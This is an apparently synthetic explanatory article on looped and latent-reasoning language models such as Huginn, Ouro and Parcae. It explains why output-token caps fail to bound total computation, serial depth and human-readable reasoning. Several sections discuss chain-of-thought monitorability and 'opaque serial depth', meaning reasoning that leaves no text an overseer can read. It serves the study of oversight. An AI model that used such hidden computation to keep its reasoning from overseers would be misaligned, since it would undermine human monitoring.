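# Hidden computation in looped and latent-reasoning language models, and what token limits miss

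## What a token limit measures in an ordinary transformer

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Most are transformers, a kind of neural network that produces its output one token at a time, and the companies that run them usually charge by the token. People therefore commonly measure how much work a model does on a task in tokens, and limit that work with an output-token cap, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate for the task.

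A token count indicates how much computation a model has done only if each token takes a known amount. In a standard transformer it does, to a good approximation. Token counts are less informative for some other designs. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and a model with latent chain of thought passes reasoning along as lists of numbers that never become words. This became a practical concern in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with looping (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

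OpenAI's API sets the cap with a parameter named max_output_tokens, which OpenAI describes as a ceiling on the tokens a model will generate. It covers both the answer and the reasoning a model writes before it. Atty, writing for OpenAI in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, explained that the company dropped the older name, max_tokens, for its o1 reasoning models because the number of tokens generated no longer matched the number returned to the customer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the customer pays for the reasoning tokens but cannot see them. A separate "reasoning effort" setting, with values from none to max on some models, influences how much a model reasons without setting a hard limit.

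### One prompt through the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, processes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

Software first splits the text into about ten tokens and looks up a vector for each, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the first hidden state at that token's position. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest Llama 2 model, 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3), and each layer updates them in two ways. Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position, compares the position's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier positions, and adds a blend of the values whose keys match best to the hidden state. The MLP, or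 feed-forward block, works on each position separately and multiplies its hidden state by large matrices of learned weights.

After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state for the final token, "is", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then uses these scores to pick a token, here "Austin". One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

For the next token, the software appends "Austin" and runs the network again. The keys and values at the earlier positions have not changed, so the software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and computes only the new position. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire sequence again for each new token, as Oakland University's *KV-Cache* illustrates. The cache is large. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, puts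 it at 512 kilobytes per token of context for a model with 64 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

The output never mentions Texas, yet Lindsey and colleagues found a pattern of activity for Texas between the ones for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route. Their method gives satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the example shows that an ordinary transformer does some reasoning that leaves no trace in its text, but not how common such reasoning is. Any argument from token counts has to allow for this hidden reasoning.

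### What one token costs

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass comes from multiplying hidden states by weight matrices. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition to a running sum, so a model with N weights, or parameters, uses about 2N FLOPs per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts the operations a transformer performs for each token. If the hidden state has d numbers, a standard layer has about 4d² weights in attention and 8d² in the MLP. A model with L layers therefore has about 12Ld² weights, a total the paper calls N, and performs about 2N operations per token. N excludes the table that turns tokens into vectors, because the model only looks up one row of it for each token.

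N has to mean active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mixtral-8×7B, which uses two of its eight experts for each token. The other six add to the model's size but not to the computation for that token.

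A model with 10 billion active parameters that writes 1,000 tokens thus performs about

2 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs.

The rule omits the work attention does to compare a new token with all the earlier ones. This work uses no weights and grows in proportion to the length of the context. How To Scale Your Model calculates that it equals the work of the weight multiplications when the context length is about eight times the width of the hidden state, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000.

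Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and a width of 4,600. By the formula in Prucs and colleagues, attention then adds about 2% to the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens after a ten-token prompt. After a 100,000-token prompt, writing the same 1,000 tokens takes almost five times the simple rule's estimate. Reading that prompt takes several hundred times the same estimate, and an output-token cap doesn't limit this computation. But it is predictable, because anyone can count a prompt's tokens before the model starts. For a given prompt, the network's design determines how much computation each further token takes.

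### Steps that must wait for each other

Total FLOPs don't measure a computation's serial depth, which is the length of its longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but with enough processors adding pairs in parallel, it takes only ten rounds. A calculation in which every step depends on the previous one can't be split up this way, so a thousand steps take a thousand rounds, however many processors are available.

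A forward pass does many operations in parallel but few in series. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four matrix multiplications per layer that must run one after another: one to compute the queries, keys and values, one to project the result of attention back into the hidden state, and two in the MLP. An 80-layer model therefore does 320 sequential multiplications per token. Some designs run attention and the MLP in parallel, which can halve this number, but it is still the same for every token, however hard the question is. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes an early observation that a model answering in one pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute".

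*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer prompt makes the computation wider but hardly any deeper, because the network processes the added positions in parallel. Depth still grows slightly because attention has to sum over all positions, and a longer sum takes more rounds. This growth is logarithmic, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). Doubling the context adds a step or two per layer.

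The KV cache does not get around this either, because it carries information only forward through the text and up through the layers. A position in layer 20 can read what earlier positions had computed by layer 19, but a result that first appears in layer 40 cannot reach layer 1 unless the model writes it as a token. The last layer's output determines which token comes out, and that token's vector enters the first layer on the next forward pass and can go through every layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the only route from later layers to earlier ones in a transformer. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer, uses this route many times.

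The lack of a path from later layers back to earlier ones affects even fairly simple questions. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave six open models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models tended to identify John Lennon in early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. Sometimes a model answered each half correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model had resolved the first half too late, when the remaining layers did not contain the fact needed for the second.

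The timing gives this mixed support, since the first answer appeared later on failed questions, on average, in only four of the six models. A more direct test copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the pass continue. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of the two layers produced the right answer. This is an upper estimate of what a second run through the stack could repair, because the best pair of layers was picked after the fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in small models trained from scratch. The upper layers had learned from single facts to turn a finished answer into output, but they could not use the same facts as a second step of reasoning. Making the upper and lower layers share weights, a simple form of looping, helped. In the cases Biran and colleagues tested, writing down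 "John Lennon" should be enough, because the name would then enter at layer 1 and leave only a question that the model can answer.

Transformers depend much more on written steps when calculations are longer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) showed that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth perform serial computations that it otherwise couldn't. In a test of this limit by He and colleagues, small transformers had to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects into a single equivalent rearrangement. Models that wrote the running result after every item solved all lengths from 8 to 128. When the experimenters erased this text before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models trained without written steps solved short sequences but failed on longer ones.

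He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about serial depth, because nobody knows how many of these problems a model could in principle solve in a single pass, and the models had learned to work them out in writing.

### Three things a cap might bound

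People may set an output-token cap to limit total computation, serial depth, or the amount of human-readable reasoning. In an ordinary transformer with a fixed prompt, the token count bounds all three.

Total computation is the easiest quantity to bound. For a prompt of P tokens and a limit of T generated tokens, the model performs at most about 2N(P + T) FLOPs plus the attention term, so anyone who knows the architecture can calculate the maximum in advance.

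A limit of T tokens caps the serial depth of an L-layer model at T passes through its L layers. The 40-layer model from the example can run 40,000 layers in series while it writes 1,000 tokens, compared with 40 for a one-token answer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the same bound in a general form, in which a sequential model can simulate a transformer with written reasoning if the sequential model's depth grows in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens.

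A token limit is harder to use as a measure of readable reasoning, because it sets a maximum on text and an overseer would rather have a minimum. The network's fixed depth sets a minimum for a given amount of serial computation. If no more than 40 layers can run in series between one token and the next, a computation 40,000 layers deep must produce at least about 1,000 tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the longest stretch of computation between readable points opaque serial depth, and for a standard transformer it is roughly proportional to the number of layers. Each token also carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while the hidden state that produced it has thousands of numbers.

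Korbak and colleagues argue that some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, but other relevant reasoning may not, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with meanings that people cannot decode. They expect current models to write more or less as humans do because they are trained on human text. The token count therefore limits how much a model can do in series without writing, but whether a reader learns the important part of the reasoning from the text is an empirical question.

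All three bounds assume that the computation per token is fixed and known. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* states a version of this assumption for the 2N rule, which holds when a network does not share parameters, meaning that it does not reuse weights for the same token. A looped transformer does reuse weights this way. If the 10-billion-parameter model ran its whole stack eight times per token, the same 1,000 tokens would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and could involve 320,000 layers in series.

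A token limit can miss computation even without looping. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that filler text, counting from 1 to 300, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on two-step questions from 46% to 60% without any written reasoning. If the filler is in the prompt, an output-token cap doesn't count it, although the model computes at every filler position.

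| Way to break the assumption | Total computation | Serial depth | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layer passes per token, as in a looped transformer | Grows with every extra pass | Grows with every extra pass | More unread steps behind each token |
| More positions that the cap does not count, such as filler text in the prompt | Grows with every position | Almost unchanged | The extra text contains none of the reasoning |
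| Steps that emit no token, as in latent chain of thought | Grows with every step | Grows with every step | These steps leave no text |

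## Looped transformers: repeating layers before each token

A looped transformer repeats the same layers before producing each token, so every extra loop adds computation and serial depth but no parameters or text. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) traces the reuse of weights across steps back to a 1986 paper on training neural networks. Among transformers, the idea started with the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeated its entire stack of layers and could vary the number of repeats for each token.

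Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied looping to a general language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They trained the model, called Huginn, on about 800 billion tokens and released it publicly. Whoever runs Huginn can choose the loop count r without changing the weights.

### One token through Huginn

Huginn has eight layers. The first two form the prelude, the middle four form the core, and the last two form the coda. Only the core repeats. In symbols, with x for the text so far:

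e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(s_r)

The prelude P turns the text into e, which contains one vector of 5,280 numbers for each position. The starting state s₀ has the same shape, but its numbers are random, so it contains no information about the prompt.

Before each loop, the model joins e and the current state end to end, giving 10,560 numbers per position. A learned matrix, the adapter, compresses these back to 5,280. The four core layers R process the result, using attention to read earlier positions as usual, and output the next state. After r loops, the coda C converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

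Geiping and colleagues explain the repeated use of e by comparing the loop to gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, using the data at each step. If e entered only once, at the start, the result of many loops would depend on the starting point alone. The random start is also meant to push the core to learn a procedure that reaches the same answer from any starting point.

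The core's last layer feeds its first layer on the next loop, so results from late layers can reach earlier layers without the model writing a token. If the core identifies John Lennon near the end of one loop, it can use the whole next loop to look up his wife.

Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers. On average, the state then settled in one or two fewer loops. This method also carries hidden information directly from one token's last loop to the next token's first.

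### Training with a random number of loops

To make r adjustable, Geiping and colleagues varied it throughout training. For each small batch of text, they drew a number from a bell curve and used its exponential as the average for a random Poisson count. They added 1 to that count so that the core always ran at least once. The loop counts averaged about 32, but most were lower and a few were much higher.

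Training normally traces the model's error back through every step, which needs more memory for each added loop. Geiping and colleagues traced it back through only the last eight loops, so a batch with 80 loops needed no more memory for this than a batch with eight. The prelude still learned from every batch because its output, e, enters each loop.

The first two attempts to train the model at full scale failed. In the first, each loop made the tokens' hidden states more alike, until they were all the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt succeeded with a much lower learning rate and layers that rescale the state after every attention step and MLP.

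### What each loop costs

The rule of about 2N FLOPs per token still works if N counts the core's parameters once for every loop:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2(N_fixed + r × N_core)

layer passes per token = L_fixed + r × L_core

Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in the four layers inside the loop and another 1.5 billion in the four layers outside it. The remaining 0.5 billion are in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. The next table shows what the formulas give for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

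| Loop count r | Tokens written | FLOPs per token | Ordinary model with the same cost per token | Layer passes per token | Layer passes in series for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 3 billion parameters | 8 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 15 billion | 7.5 billion parameters | 20 | 20,000 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 51 billion | 25.5 billion parameters | 68 | 68,000 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 99 billion | 49.5 billion parameters | 132 | 132,000 |
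| 64 | 1,000 | 195 billion | 97.5 billion parameters | 260 | 260,000 |

From the first row to the last, computation and serial depth both grow 32.5-fold while the token count stays at 1,000. Geiping and colleagues give the equivalent size at r = 32 as 50 billion parameters, which matches the table here once the 0.5 billion parameters in the token embedding table are included. Huginn uses the embedding table again to score the vocabulary, which adds about 1 billion FLOPs to every row.

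The formula again omits attention's comparisons with earlier tokens, which the model repeats in every layer pass. A formula from Hegazy and colleagues includes them, and for Huginn it implies about 11% more computation at a context of 4,096 tokens, regardless of loop count. The model also loops over the prompt, so a long prompt takes 32.5 times as much computation to process at r = 64 as at r = 1.

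Models that use the same amount of compute can differ in ability. Even at r = 32, Huginn performed about as well on most standard tests as OLMo-7B, an older ordinary model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on three times as much text.

An output-token cap can bound Huginn's computation and serial depth only when combined with a maximum for r. Someone who knows the cap, the prompt length and the model's size, but not r, cannot tell which row of the table applies.

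### Memory for the loops

Every loop produces new keys and values in the core, and a standard implementation stores them in a separate KV cache for each loop. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) calculate that Huginn's cache at r = 16 takes 1,402 kilobytes per token, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens needs about 5.5 gigabytes. At r = 32, the same calculation gives almost twice as much.

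Huginn can instead keep a single cache for the core and overwrite it in each loop. This takes 165 kilobytes per token, regardless of the number of loops. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found no loss of accuracy. Huginn solved 32.5% of the problems with the single cache and 30.9% with a separate cache for each loop.

Sharing a cache across loops hurts other models more. Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), repeats its whole stack four times. In the same test, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro fell from 78.1% to 0.2% with a single cache. The Ouro paper had reported a loss of at most 0.3 points when the model kept only the last loop's cache while writing its answer, and more than ten points when the loops also shared a cache for the prompt. Schwethelm and colleagues shared the prompt cache too,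 which may explain part of the disagreement, but the drop they measured was far larger than ten points.

Only Huginn tolerates a single cache, likely because its state settles as it loops. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran several looped models for 128 loops. Huginn's state quickly approached a fixed point and then barely changed, whereas Ouro's kept drifting. When the state barely changes between loops, neither do its keys and values, so it matters little which loop's version a later token reads. Weight sharing alone cannot explain the difference between the two models, because both compute keys and values with the same weights in every loop.

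*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) likewise finds that only some looped designs tolerate a shared cache. Koi-4B, described in *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026), is one of them. With four loops, it needs 7.5 gigabytes of cache for a 128,000-token request if each loop has its own cache, and 3 gigabytes if the loops share one. Sharing the cache lowers the model's scores by 0 to 3%.

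Cache sharing also affects how long a computation can continue without passing through text. If each loop has its own cache, the first loop at a new token reads only what the first loop computed at earlier tokens. A hidden chain of steps can then be no longer than the number of layer passes for one token, which is 132 in Huginn at r = 32. If all loops overwrite a single cache, the first loop at a new token reads the keys and values that the last loop left at the previous token. Hidden results can then pass from each token to the next, so a chain can run through the whole answer, though a trained model may make little use of this.

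### Time, and how to hide it

Ordinary loops run one after another, so each one delays the token. Schwethelm and colleagues timed Huginn with 2 to 16 loops on an H100, a data-center GPU, and found that the time per token rose almost exactly linearly with the number of loops. With short contexts and few simultaneous requests, the prelude and coda together took about 2.8 milliseconds and each loop about 2.3. A token therefore takes about 7 milliseconds at r = 2 and 40 at r = 16. An outsider who can time the tokens could notice a change in the number of loops, which can't be seen from the token count.

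The GPU spends most of those 2.3 milliseconds fetching the core's weights from memory. It can then apply them to several hidden states in almost the same time as to one. A ByteDance team's Parallel Loop Transformer (*Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling*, 2025) exploits this by overlapping the loops of neighboring tokens.

Suppose such a model has three loops and has just written token 10. The GPU prepares three inputs:

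- Loop 1 receives the vector for token 10.
- Loop 2 receives the vector for token 10 plus the state that loop 1 produced at token 9.
- Loop 3 receives the vector for token 10 plus the state that loop 2 produced at token 9.

The three do not depend on each other, so the GPU runs them together in one pass. The output of loop 3 then determines token 11. To save memory, the later loops read the first loop's KV cache and keep their own keys and values only for the most recent 64 tokens.

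The ByteDance team tested the design on a mixture-of-experts model with 680 million active parameters. Running two loops doubled the computation per token, whether the loops were ordinary or overlapped. A token took 4.8 milliseconds without loops, 9.4 with two ordinary loops, and 4.9 with two overlapped loops. The cache grew from 280 to 560 megabytes with ordinary loops, but only to 284 with overlapped ones.

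The gap between generation time and computation widens with more loops. In *InfuseLoop*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a variant with eight overlapped loops that did roughly eight times the arithmetic of the same model without loops but took only 23% longer to generate text. Neither the number of tokens nor the generation time would give a good estimate of the computation in such a model.

With overlapping, a model that writes 1,000 tokens makes only 1,000 passes through its stack in series, the same as an ordinary transformer, however many loops it uses. In the example, token 10 goes through the stack only once before token 11 appears. As Sun and colleagues point out, the earlier loops used to predict token 11 ran before token 10 was available. However, the model can pass a hidden state from the top of the stack at one token to the bottom at the next. With eight loops, a chain of unread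 computation can therefore be eight passes long, spread over eight tokens.

The shift by one token also makes the model harder to train well, because each later loop works with a state from the neighboring position instead of its own. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter coding models with one to four overlapped loops and got the best results with two. They found that the mismatch between neighboring states stays about the same size at every loop, while the benefit of each additional loop shrinks.

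Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, found a fault that is easier to fix. The token's vector and the state added to it can differ greatly in size, in which case the larger one dominates the sum. Rescaling the two separately and mixing them in equal parts recovered most of the lost quality. Sun and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the original design's training error with as few as four loops. Their variant also gives each loop the states that shallower loops produced one step earlier, and with some extra rescaling it trained stably up to eight loops. The two-loop limit that Yang and colleagues found is therefore probably due to the original design, not to overlapping in general.

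Existing models can also overlap their loops. Geiping, Yang and Su (2025) did this with Huginn, without retraining it, in *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models*. Their software produces a draft token after a few loops, then starts on the next position while it continues to refine both. It may replace a draft several times, and finalizes a token only when its state has nearly stopped changing. On four sets of mathematics and programming problems, the method generated text 4.4 to 4.8 times as fast as ordinary generation with 32 loops, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

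The method shortens generation time without reducing computation. By the paper's formula, a simplified version with four loops between drafts uses about 20% more FLOPs than ordinary generation at r = 32, because the prelude and coda run again for every draft. Discarded drafts don't count toward an output-token cap, since they never become part of the answer.

### Which layers to repeat

Ouro follows the Universal Transformer and repeats all its layers, while Huginn repeats only the middle ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in models with 730 million parameters, all trained on the same 336 billion tokens. Each model stored 28 layers and made 112 layer passes per token. One ran all 28 layers four times. Another ran the first eight layers once, the next 12 eight times, and the last eight once. Repeating only the middle layers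 raised scores by 12 points on MATH-500 and seven on GSM8K, but made little consistent difference on tests of stored knowledge.

Ekbote and colleagues found instead that repeating the whole stack usually gives the best model for a given number of parameters. The two results are compatible, because they compared designs with the same number of loops, which gave the whole-stack models more computation. In a 12-layer model with four loops, repeating every layer takes 48 layer passes, and repeating only the middle third takes 24. When they compared models by training computation, repeating the middle gave better results at the lower budgets.

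The choice also determines how steeply compute rises with r. In a model like Ouro, almost everything is inside the loop, so four loops take nearly four times as much compute as one. In Huginn, they take 2.5 times as much.

### How the input returns, and what keeps the state stable

Ouro's loops receive only the previous state, with no fresh copy of the input. When Huang and colleagues re-injected the input in their middle-loop model, it gained 6.6 points on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and four to five points on two programming tests, but lost 3.6 points on MATH-500. They suggest that the repeated input may pull the state back toward the input when a calculation needs to move away from it.

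In these experiments, starting from the prelude's output worked better than Huginn's random start on six of ten tests, mostly by small margins. Huang and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. They also did not test loop counts beyond those used in training, where a random start might help more.

Re-injection matters for stability as well as for scores. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, analyze a simplified loop without attention or MLPs:

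hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e

Here h is the state, e is the input, and A and B are matrices. If A enlarges some part of the state by 10% per loop, that part grows about 21-fold over 32 loops. If A shrinks it by 10% per loop, about 3% of the starting value remains after 32 loops, and the state settles at a value determined by e.

If the model only adds e to the state, A leaves the state unchanged, which puts the model on the border between the two cases. Huginn's adapter allows any A, including ones that enlarge the state. In experiments by Prairie and colleagues with a similar adapter, the training runs that failed had learned an A that enlarges the state. Their model, Parcae, restricts A to multiplying each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while an otherwise similar model with neither this restriction nor Huginn's extra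 rescaling succeeded only at the lowest.

The simplified loop leaves out most of what a transformer does, and its conclusions don't directly apply to models like Huginn and Ouro that rescale the state in every layer. Blayney and colleagues therefore tested complete but untrained 12-layer networks. None of the rescaling schemes they tried gave a stable state without re-injection. Adding re-injection stabilized the state under most of them, but not under Ouro's.

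Hegazy and colleagues control the state with a gate that sets, for each number in the state, what share of the old value to keep and what share to take from the core's output. At the start of training, the gate keeps about 98% of the old value, and the model gradually learns where to make larger changes. A loop that leaves the state almost unchanged still takes as many FLOPs as the first one, so a stable state saves compute only if the model stops early.

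Some designs let the computation differ slightly from loop to loop. Ekbote and colleagues added a small set of extra weights for each loop, which increased the parameter count by 1 to 4%. The extra weights helped more with four or eight loops than with two.

Developers can also add loops to a model that has already been trained. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts OLMo-2 1B, an ordinary model with 16 layers, by using layers 1 to 7 as the prelude, 8 to 11 as the core and 12 to 16 as the coda, and training it further. One version was trained with an average of 32 loops. With 32 loops, it makes 140 layer passes per token, compared with 16 in the original.

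## What extra loops gain, and where the gains stop

One can isolate the effect of loops by changing only the loop count and keeping the amount of text the model writes fixed. Multiple-choice tests meet this condition exactly, because the model writes nothing and software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers.

### More loops with the same weights

Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on SciQ, a set of fairly easy science questions. It scored 47% with one loop, 85% with four, 92% with eight and 94% with 16. Running 32 loops instead of 16 nearly doubled the computation per token but did not improve the score.

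Harder tasks benefited from more loops. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 35% with 32. A version with weights averaged over the end of training solved 39% with 64 loops, so the gains had almost stopped by then. The model also writes out its working on GSM8K, so the amount of text can vary a little. On the ARC Challenge set of harder science questions, accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt held only the question, after about 20 when it included one solved example, and after about 32 when it included 25 to 50 examples.

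Huginn's published scores for 4 to 16 loops are only roughly comparable with those for 1 and 32, probably because the table mixes two scoring rules. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short description, Huginn's score in the table rises from 49% at 16 loops to 65% at 32, but Geiping and colleagues also write that it is near its peak by eight. On OpenBookQA, Huginn appears to do worse with four loops than with one, and worse than guessing.

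One loop is also a poor baseline, because Huginn was trained to work with about 32. Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same layers that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens of text, this model scored 73% on SciQ and 2% on GSM8K, while Huginn with 32 loops scored 81% and 9% at the same point in training. The fully trained Huginn scored only 47% on SciQ when it ran a single loop. Looping therefore helped, but much less than comparing 1 and 32 loops of the same model suggests, and Huginn used about 16 times as much computation per token as the single-loop model.

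The Ouro models show the same pattern over fewer loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, describes two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and built to run four loops. The "Thinking" versions were trained further on written reasoning. The next table gives percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems that the Thinking models work through in writing.

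| Loops | MMLU, Ouro 1.4B | MMLU, Ouro 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

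The second loop adds 16 to 19 points on MMLU, and the fourth adds about one. Beyond four loops, scores fall slowly for the base models and steeply for the larger Thinking model, which has 2.6 billion parameters. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, that model did best with three loops, at 70%, and fell to 39% with eight. A small loss of accuracy at each token may add up over the thousands of tokens in a Thinking model's solution.

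Ouro ran eight loops for its first 3 trillion training tokens. Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four because the training error kept spiking, and the finished model could no longer make good use of the other four. One measure kept improving past four loops, as the models gave fewer harmful answers to 330 prohibited requests. But a model that is getting worse at everything else may also get worse at giving harmful answers, so this is weak evidence that the extra loops still help.

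### Equal parameters, unequal computation

Ouro is best known for matching ordinary models two to three times its size. Zhu and colleagues compared it with several families of open models, including Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B, four loops | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B, four loops | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
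| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The comparison is by stored parameters. Ouro runs nearly all its weights four times, so the smaller model does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with more than 5 billion parameters, and the larger one as much as a model with about 10 billion. Both use more computation than the Qwen3 models they roughly match, but less memory for weights.

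The training data also differed, and Ouro's last stages included many worked solutions to mathematics problems. The large lead on MATH-500 is particularly hard to interpret. In the same evaluation, Google's Gemma 3 1B solved 2% of the school problems in GSM8K but 41% of the much harder ones in MATH-500, which suggests that some of these scores depend heavily on how the test was set up. Among the Thinking models, which all write out long reasoning, Ouro 2.6B scored slightly higher than Qwen3 8B on OlympiadBench (76% to 75%) but lower on AIME 2025 (50% to 67%).

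Prairie and colleagues removed the difference in data by training Parcae and ordinary transformers of the same size on the same text. They looped the middle third of Parcae's layers eight times. On Core, a combined score on a range of standard language tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae scored 28.4 and the ordinary model 25.5. A 770-million-parameter Parcae scored 25.1, close to the 1.3-billion-parameter ordinary model. Looping a third of the layers eight times takes about 3.3 times the computation of running every layer once, so the smaller Parcae again used more computation than the larger ordinary model.

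### Stored knowledge and the use of it

If loops reuse the same weights, they should not let a model store more facts. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training small models to memorize biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, each with a gender, birth date, university, major and employer. They used the probabilities each model gave to the correct details to calculate how many bits of information it had stored. Models with one loop and with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

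A second experiment tested what models can do with a small amount of knowledge. The models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions, with all results taken modulo 23, and give the answer without intermediate steps. For the longest expressions, with up to 24 operations, the results were:

| Model | Different layers | Layer passes per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no loops | 3 | 3 | 11.0% |
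| Three layers, four loops | 3 | 12 | 92.2% |
| Six layers, two loops | 6 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Twelve layers, no loops | 12 | 12 | 34.8% |

The last three models do the same amount of computation per token, so extra arithmetic doesn't fully explain why looping helped. Looping probably helped because each level of an expression needs the same rules, which a looped model can learn once, while an ordinary model has to learn them again in every layer that might need them. Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage on questions that chain three invented facts, such as who the teacher of someone's instructor is. Models with more loops learned to answer these questions from fewer examples.

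Huginn's results fit this division: it had stored fewer facts than OLMo-7B but could use facts given in the prompt about as well. On OpenBookQA, Huginn scored 38% and OLMo-7B 42%. When the prompt stated a relevant fact, they scored 49% and 50%.

### What one loop is worth

These tests leave open whether looping is a good use of computation in general. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models to estimate how many unshared layers a repeated layer can replace. Every model made 20 layer passes per token. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. The looped models had two unshared layers at each end and, between them, a block of eight layers run twice, four layers run four times, or two layers run eight times. Models of the same width therefore used almost the same amount of computation per token, but those with more loops had fewer parameters.

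They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error on unseen text from its size and the amount of training text. In place of the usual parameter count it uses

effective parameters = N_fixed + r^φ × N_core

where N_fixed and N_core are the parameters outside and inside the loop, as in the cost formula. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks. If φ were 0, repeating it would gain nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

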